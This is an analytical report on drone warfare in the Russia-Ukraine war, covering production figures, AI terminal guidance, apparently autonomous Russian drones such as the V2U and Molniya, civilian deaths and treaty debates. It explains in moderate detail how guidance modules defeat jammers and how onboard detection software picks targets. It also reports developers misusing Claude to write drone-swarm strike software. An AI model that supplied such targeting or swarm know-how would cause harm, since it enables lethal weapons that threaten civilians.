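Ukraine publishes more production figures than Russia, but they don't all measure the same thing. Bondar put Ukrainian output at about 800,000 drones in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, and expected up to 5 million in 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November RBC-Ukraine reported a figure of 8–9 million for FPV drones alone. Kryzhanivska reported that Ukraine had allocated about €30 billion to buy 9 million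 drones in 2026. That is more than €3,000 each, so the total probably includes many larger aircraft.

The headline of *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) misstates the ministry's numbers. Deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, an increase of about 270%. These numbers also measure what the agency received rather than what Ukraine produced.

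Parfonov puts Russia's capacity at an estimated 19,000 FPV drones a day, or about 7 million a year if every factory ran at full output. The gap with Ukraine is modest, since its reported 8–9 million a year would be about 22,000 to 25,000 a day. Estimates for earlier years are even less certain. Bendett told the CSIS audience that Russia had "probably" used up to 4 million drones in 2024, but told the Center for the National Interest that each side had fielded 1.4 to 1.6 million. The lower estimate may not be independent, because it is close to the 1.4 million that Putin had announced for Russian production that year.

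Drone numbers alone do not explain who is winning. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found that Ukraine usually innovates first, while Russia copies Ukraine's innovations and often scales them more effectively. Bendett described the same pattern, with fibre-optic drones as the main exception. Russia narrowed the gap in 2025 and concentrated about 1,700 drone crews in the sector that included Pokrovsk. It took most of the city but did not break through Ukrainian lines.

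By the following spring Ukraine had regained the advantage, according to The Kyiv Independent. Russia had lost access to Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite service, and had nothing comparable. Ukraine was also hitting depots and command posts far behind the front. Putiata said that Russia had once kept supplies 60 to 80 kilometres from the front but had moved them to 100 or 120 kilometres away, and sometimes farther.

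The article relies heavily on Putiata and the American analyst Rob Lee, who wrote the Rubicon study, according to Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia’s Rubikon Center* (2026). Its agreement with that study is therefore not independent confirmation. But other analysts reached a similar view. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* credited drones for much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles in five days in February 2026. In July, *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) also linked the war's change in momentum to Ukraine's drones.

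If that is right, Ukraine's advantage lasted longer than three months. Bendett's estimate fits a device that an enemy can take apart better than it fits trained pilots, satellite access or a good supply system, which are much harder to copy. Still, the balance is not settled. The trouble with Starshield shows that Ukraine, too, depends on a company it does not control. In November 2026 Viktor Kevlyuk, of Ukraine's Centre for Defence Strategies, warned that Russia's new branch, with its single digital network, was taking drone warfare to a new level.

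### Lessons for other armies

Bendett's main advice to Western governments is to buy faster. He told Jacobsen that they should cut bureaucracy, let smaller companies compete and give soldiers real influence over what a weapon must do and how it changes. Bondar said Ukraine's Ministry of Defence can test a commercial system, choose it and sign a contract within a week. Soldiers' involvement matters as much as speed, because pilots are the first to know when a new jamming frequency has made last month's drone useless.

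Buying quickly also left Ukraine with what Ukrainians called a "zoo" of machines that could not share information, and Bendett described uneven equipment on the Russian side. Both countries created drone branches partly to set standards. The better lesson is therefore to let units buy and modify drones quickly while requiring common radios, software and data formats. Bendett also acknowledged that the United States lacks Ukraine's urgency because it is not fighting for survival. He cited the P-51 Mustang, which went from blueprint to flying prototype in about five months during the 1940s, as an example of what urgency can do. Modern procurement, however, is often slowest after the prototype is built.

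Bendett also warns that these skills are spreading. People can learn from online videos how to assemble and fly FPV drones, and armed groups in the Middle East, Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America already use similar weapons. He is right that this lowers the cost of a dangerous attack, but it does not give a small group the factories, repeaters and trained crews that let an army fly hundreds of drones a day along a front.

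Other states can also learn directly from Ukraine. Zelensky said that more than 200 Ukrainian drone pilots had gone to the Persian Gulf by March 2026 to help defend against Iranian drones. Ukraine has also signed defence agreements with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

Some American officers object that a war with China would look nothing like the war in Ukraine. Bendett replied that wars rarely go as planned and that the enemy also affects how they unfold. The United States entered Afghanistan with an overwhelming advantage, he said, yet the Taliban were still there twenty years later.

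This is a good argument against confidence, but it does not show which weapons would matter against China. An FPV drone that flies 15 kilometres cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, which is more than 100 kilometres wide. Long-range drones, uncrewed boats and cheap interceptors are much more relevant there, as is the danger of relying on one satellite network. Short-range drones could still matter once troops had landed. The Ukrainian experience applies most directly to a land war with Russia, and Estonian intelligence says Estonia must prepare for drones across its whole territory at once.

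### Evolution or revolution?

CNAS concluded in 2024 that drones were an evolution in warfare, not a revolution. An article in War on the Rocks explained a similar view, that drones mattered because they worked with other weapons. The most important combination in Ukraine, it argued, was an unarmed drone that found a target and artillery that hit it. The article cited Edmonds and Bendett on how drones connect Russian scouts to guns. On this account, drones made an existing way of fighting faster and more accurate.

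That description of the front is now out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations puts drones' share of front-line casualties at 75–85%. RUSI's *The Future of War*, featuring the retired American general David Petraeus, puts it at nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded. These figures count different things and probably depend heavily on Ukrainian reporting, but both attribute most casualties to drones. A Ukrainian drone officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?* (2026) said that the zone in which drones hunt anything that moves was 3 to 5 kilometres deep in 2023–24. By June 2026 it reached up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact, according to Sokolov's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*.

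Petraeus calls the change revolutionary and says that traditional armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped. Clark (2026), in *Ukraine’s Forward Drone Line*, similarly argues that small arms cause only 2% of casualties and that a line of drone teams has replaced the forward line of troops. Bendett may have come to a similar view. CNAS titled his August 2026 podcast interview *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026), though a headline is weak evidence of his views.

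The 2024 finding holds up better as a claim about how armies win. Infantry still have to occupy ground, even if they spend months underground. Drones have mostly helped the defender by making it dangerous to gather troops for an attack. Russia's best drone units could not produce a breakthrough in 2025, and Ukraine's gains in 2026 also depended on satellite communications and Russia's shortage of soldiers. Drones have brought revolutionary change for troops within 25 kilometres of the front, but neither army has yet found a way to win the war with them.

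## How much autonomy is in use and who decides to strike

Most of the autonomy in use in Ukraine is terminal guidance, which covers only the last stretch of a drone's flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes how this works on the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that the enemy can't use the targeting software on a captured drone, and then flies towards the target area. If jamming weakens the signal, the pilot can switch on cruise control, which holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. When a target appears on the video, the pilot confirms it and locks on, and the software takes over steering. The pilot can make small corrections while the link lasts, and if it drops, the drone finishes the attack alone.

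A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. This defeats many portable Russian jammers, which protect a circle of only 200 to 300 metres, because a drone that locks on from outside the circle no longer needs its pilot once inside.

Russia has put basic terminal guidance on every mass-produced version of its cheap Molniya drone, according to Bondar. Once the operator has locked on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background. It does not distinguish a tank from a tractor, so it will not correct an operator who locks on to the wrong object.

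Terminal guidance often fails before the drone can lock on. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War called the technology "raw". FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away, the software had trouble with moving targets, and quadcopters struggled to get within range. The technology worked better on fixed-wing drones. The CSIS study gives a longer average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, so performance probably depends heavily on the camera and the software. Even after a successful lock, the drone usually hits a tank somewhere other than its weakest point.

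### What the 80% figure means

In an article for the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), Bendett and David Kirichenko wrote that, according to "the latest estimates", adding AI had raised the strike rate of Ukraine's FPV drones from 30–50% to around 80%. The numbers probably come from Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme that supports defence start-ups. In a July 2024 Reuters report carried by the Kyiv Post, Makarchuk said that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and predicted that drones with AI could reach about 80%. If he is the source, Bendett and Kirichenko presented his 80% forecast as a result already achieved.

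Later evidence gives the forecast some support. The CSIS study, based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, reported a rise from about 10–20% to 70–80%. But Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a Forbes article, reported that the 80% came from developers and that front-line commanders described mixed results. Developers have products to sell, and they may count only the drones that locked on, leaving out those that crashed or lost their signal earlier.

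If each drone has the same independent chance of hitting, a crew needs an average of 2.5 drones per hit at a 40% hit rate, the middle of the older range, and 1.25 at 80%. For at least a 95% chance of at least one hit, the crew needs six drones at 40% but only two at 80%. Makarchuk estimated that a simple targeting system would add $150 to the price of a drone. Even with that addition to a $500 drone, raising the hit rate from 40% to 80% would cut the average cost per hit from $1,250 to about $810.

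A jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next, so in practice the attempts are not independent. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. The number of drones saved depends on the pilot too. Makarchuk said that new pilots might hit only 10% of the time, or once per ten drones, so terminal guidance probably helps beginners much more than experts. CSIS reported that crews using it could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

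At first, few crews had drones with autonomy. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of autonomy to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot told Reuters (2025) that he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without autonomy.

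### Learning from two million hours of video

Ukraine's two million hours of battlefield video come from a non-profit that collects the feeds of more than 15,000 drone crews. To train software to recognise targets, people must first mark and label the vehicles, guns and soldiers in selected frames. The model predicts what is in each frame, and training adjusts it to reduce its errors. Developers then test it on footage they kept out of training.

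The footage is valuable because it shows the conditions in which the drones will fight, and Ukraine has offered to share its drone database with allies, UNITED24 Media reported. But no single drone needs all of the footage, and the CSIS study found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models that are trained on small datasets, run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain.

Bendett told Jacobsen that more data probably improves a machine's chances of acting correctly but does not guarantee that it will. Even people get disoriented on this battlefield, and an onboard computer may respond worse than a person to a small change. A model that has learned to recognise a truck in summer may miss the same truck under snow or a new kind of netting. The drone can't fix this in flight, so engineers have to collect new examples, retrain the model and load it onto the next batch. Video also records what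 a pilot saw, but usually not why the pilot held fire. When Jacobsen asked whether simulated battles could multiply the real data, Bendett said that someone who works directly with AI should answer.

### Has Russia used AI weapons?

In 2022 CNA found no visible Russian use of AI weapons in Ukraine. Gregory Allen reached a similar conclusion that year in CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. Allen was responding to press reports that the KUB-BLA, a small Russian attack drone, could identify targets with AI. The claim was based on two press releases. One advertised software for industry and farming and did not mention the KUB-BLA. The other described an aiming method consistent with an operator picking the target from the drone's video.

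In mid to late 2023 Russia began using machine vision on the Lancet-3, and software handled a limited part of some attacks. One Lancet operator described switching on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach. The manufacturer's claims still need checking. The company said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path in the footage looked like a human pilot's.

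Bendett said in 2024 that he could not establish whether Russia had used AI-enabled weapons. In February 2025, he and Kirichenko wrote that the Russian military kept a human "firmly in the loop" for the decision to kill, "at least for now". In a December 2025 interview with Jacobsen, he described reports of small-scale use by both sides, with people still controlling most drones. He added that "we have not yet seen fully autonomous UAV swarms".

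These answers are easier to reconcile if "AI weapon" can mean either a weapon that uses AI to hit a target a person chose or one that chooses its own targets. A Lancet that locks onto a target its operator chose uses AI but isn't fully autonomous. By 2025 there was good evidence that Russia used software to steer drones into targets, but it was much less clear whether Russia also let software choose the targets.

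### The V2U

The V2U is the best-documented case of a Russian drone that may choose its own targets. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six, and that no operator had to authorise the final strike. According to the CSIS study of March 2025, autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but in April 2026 Bondar judged that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

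Much of the evidence for Bondar's judgement comes from the hardware of V2Us that Ukraine intercepted. Those intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could have reached them. Those from October and November had no modem or other outside link. They carried a camera, a laser altimeter and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer that reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available program for detecting objects in images.

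Without a modem on the drone, nobody could have approved a target during the flight. That doesn't prove that the drone chose one, because people could have selected it before launch, as they do with a cruise missile. The V2U's camera and computer don't prove it either, since it also uses them to navigate by the terrain. The detection software is stronger evidence, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would have little use for it.

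Bondar also relies on how the drones behaved. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. They may have chosen the target as a swarm, but an operator might also have redirected them, because this happened before the first interceptions Bondar describes, when V2Us still carried modems. The most striking behaviour and the clearest hardware evidence of autonomy therefore come from different versions of the drone. The evidence for swarming is weaker still. Bondar thinks the coloured markings on their wings may help the drones recognise one another, but she says this cannot be confirmed.

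Almost all of this information comes from Ukraine's military intelligence service, electronic warfare specialists and soldiers. The Institute for the Study of War also relied on a Ukrainian specialist, so its agreement with Bondar is not independent confirmation. Bendett says only that the V2U "reportedly" contains American components. His caution was reasonable, but outside experts can physically examine a circuit board, unlike an official's claim. It seems about right to say that the later V2Us likely contain American components.

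### The Molniya strikes of 2026

In summer 2026 similar technology appeared on the much more common Molniya. Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). On 1 July the Russian news site infox.ru (2026) reported that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no antennas had hit a Ukrainian target. The site was repeating a post by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, so its report is not Russian confirmation.

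Five days later, a Molniya killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had chosen where to send it, but Ukrainian investigators concluded that AI had picked the final target, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, CNN Brasil (2026) reported. Investigators found another Jetson Orin and unencrypted recognition software in the wreckage, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026).

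This is better evidence than the V2U incident of May 2025, because investigators could read the code to see what the drone was built to look for. It still comes from Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage. The code shows what the drone could recognise, but investigators would need a record from its computer to know what it selected on a particular flight.

The choice of the Molniya-2 matters because Russia uses so many of them, reportedly launching about 2,200 in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) links the AI version to the 50th Varyag Brigade, working with Rubicon, so Russia's best drone units have it rather than the whole army.

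The same article summarises a report by the American AI company Anthropic about Russian developers who had used its Claude model to write software for drone swarms. The software was meant to let drones share information, carry on after losses and order strikes without an operator. The developers trained its vision component on combat video from Ukraine, and one of its target categories was "human". Anthropic thought they were probably a small team of freelancers and could not verify their claim that the MOD had helped to fund them. It blocked their accounts. The report shows that some Russian engineers want to build such a swarm, but it does not show that one has flown in combat.

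Ukraine has made similar claims about its own drones, saying in 2023 that it was already using autonomous drones without human oversight. In May 2025 its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a mothership that could find and strike targets with two FPV drones on its own, though the Institute for the Study of War thought it was unclear how autonomous the system was. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that some long-range attacks used a "swarm" of about 20 drones, but people oversaw the AI that spotted targets and planned routes. The CSIS study found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces still left strike decisions to people. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelensky has since warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

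If the Ukrainian findings are correct, these events make what Bendett and Kirichenko wrote in February 2025 about the human in the loop out of date, but they do not contradict Bendett's later view that people control most drones. Russia is still working hard to keep pilots connected to their drones, and remote pilots steer the long-range drones that Moroziuk said struck Kyiv. The researcher Anna Nadibaidze argued in Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026) that talk of "killer robots" misses what matters about the Zaporizhzhia strike, and that Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI.

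### Civilians, hackers and responsibility

Bendett's main ethical concern is that software will mistake civilians for soldiers. The two are already hard to tell apart near the front, where Russian troops have attacked in civilian cars. He and Kirichenko asked what would happen if Ukraine trained its drones to spare civilians and Russian soldiers then dressed as civilians to avoid them. Ukraine would have to either accept that some attackers would get through, or loosen the rule and put real civilians at risk. A human pilot faces the same problem but can wait, look again or ask someone. A commander in Ukraine's 128th Brigade told Bendett and Kirichenko that AI should be used only to guide weapons to coordinates that people had set in advance.

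El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) noted that some experts argue AI weapons could be safer than human pilots. That is possible where pilots make mistakes because they are tired or have a poor picture, but AI does not help when the harm is deliberate. Residents of Kherson accuse Russian pilots of hunting civilians with drones, and better recognition software would make such attacks easier.

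Bendett also worries that an enemy could hack or corrupt an autonomous weapon and turn it against its operators. The newest V2Us have no radio link, so an enemy can't hack them in flight, but their operators can't call them off either. An enemy could still tamper with the software or its training data before launch.

The third concern is who is responsible for a wrongful strike. In Zaporizhzhia, those who might be responsible include the crew that launched the drone, the commander who approved its use and the engineers who decided what it should look for. The laws of war already require those who plan an attack to do what they feasibly can to verify the target. A commander who sends a drone to find and choose its own targets in a city can't meet that duty by blaming the software. Responsibility is harder to assign when a drone performed well in testing and then failed in a way that nobody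 expected.

### A treaty or national limits?

Bendett and Kirichenko argued that a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons is improbable because states expect these weapons to give them an advantage, Russia and China will not stop developing them, and the parts are ordinary commercial goods, such as the small Raspberry Pi computer. They proposed that states adopt limits unilaterally, guided by evolving international law, and suggested that the need for public support gives democracies a reason to do so.

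They are probably right about a comprehensive ban, but most of their reasons count against unilateral limits too. A country that fears falling behind Russia has even less reason to restrain itself alone than to join a treaty that binds its allies and some of its rivals. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan, quoted in the Lieber Institute article, doubted that existing rules on human involvement would last against such adversaries. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, likewise fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

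Supporters of a treaty can also reply that many of them want something narrower than a comprehensive ban. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting where, when and against what the others may be used. Such rules could still allow terminal guidance against a tank that a pilot has chosen, but not a drone that searches for the category "human". A treaty also would not have to control the parts used to build these weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chemicals as weapons, but factories all over the world still handle the same chemicals for peaceful purposes.

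This is a good answer to the argument about commercial parts, but it doesn't solve the problem of Russia. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which supporters often cite, changed the behaviour even of some countries that never signed, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because of the Russian threat. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a Molniya can look the same from outside whether an operator or its software decides to strike. Investigators learned what they did in Zaporizhzhia partly because the code was unencrypted, and a government that wanted to hide a violation could easily encrypt its code.

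The main UN talks take place in Geneva, in an expert group that works by consensus, so Russia or any other member can block a text. The group has until 2026 to draft elements of an agreement, and its mandate leaves open whether the result will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had wanted new international law by then. Support for negotiations is broad. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But in November 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution. A treaty negotiated outside Geneva could avoid Russia's veto, but it would probably begin without Russia or the United States.
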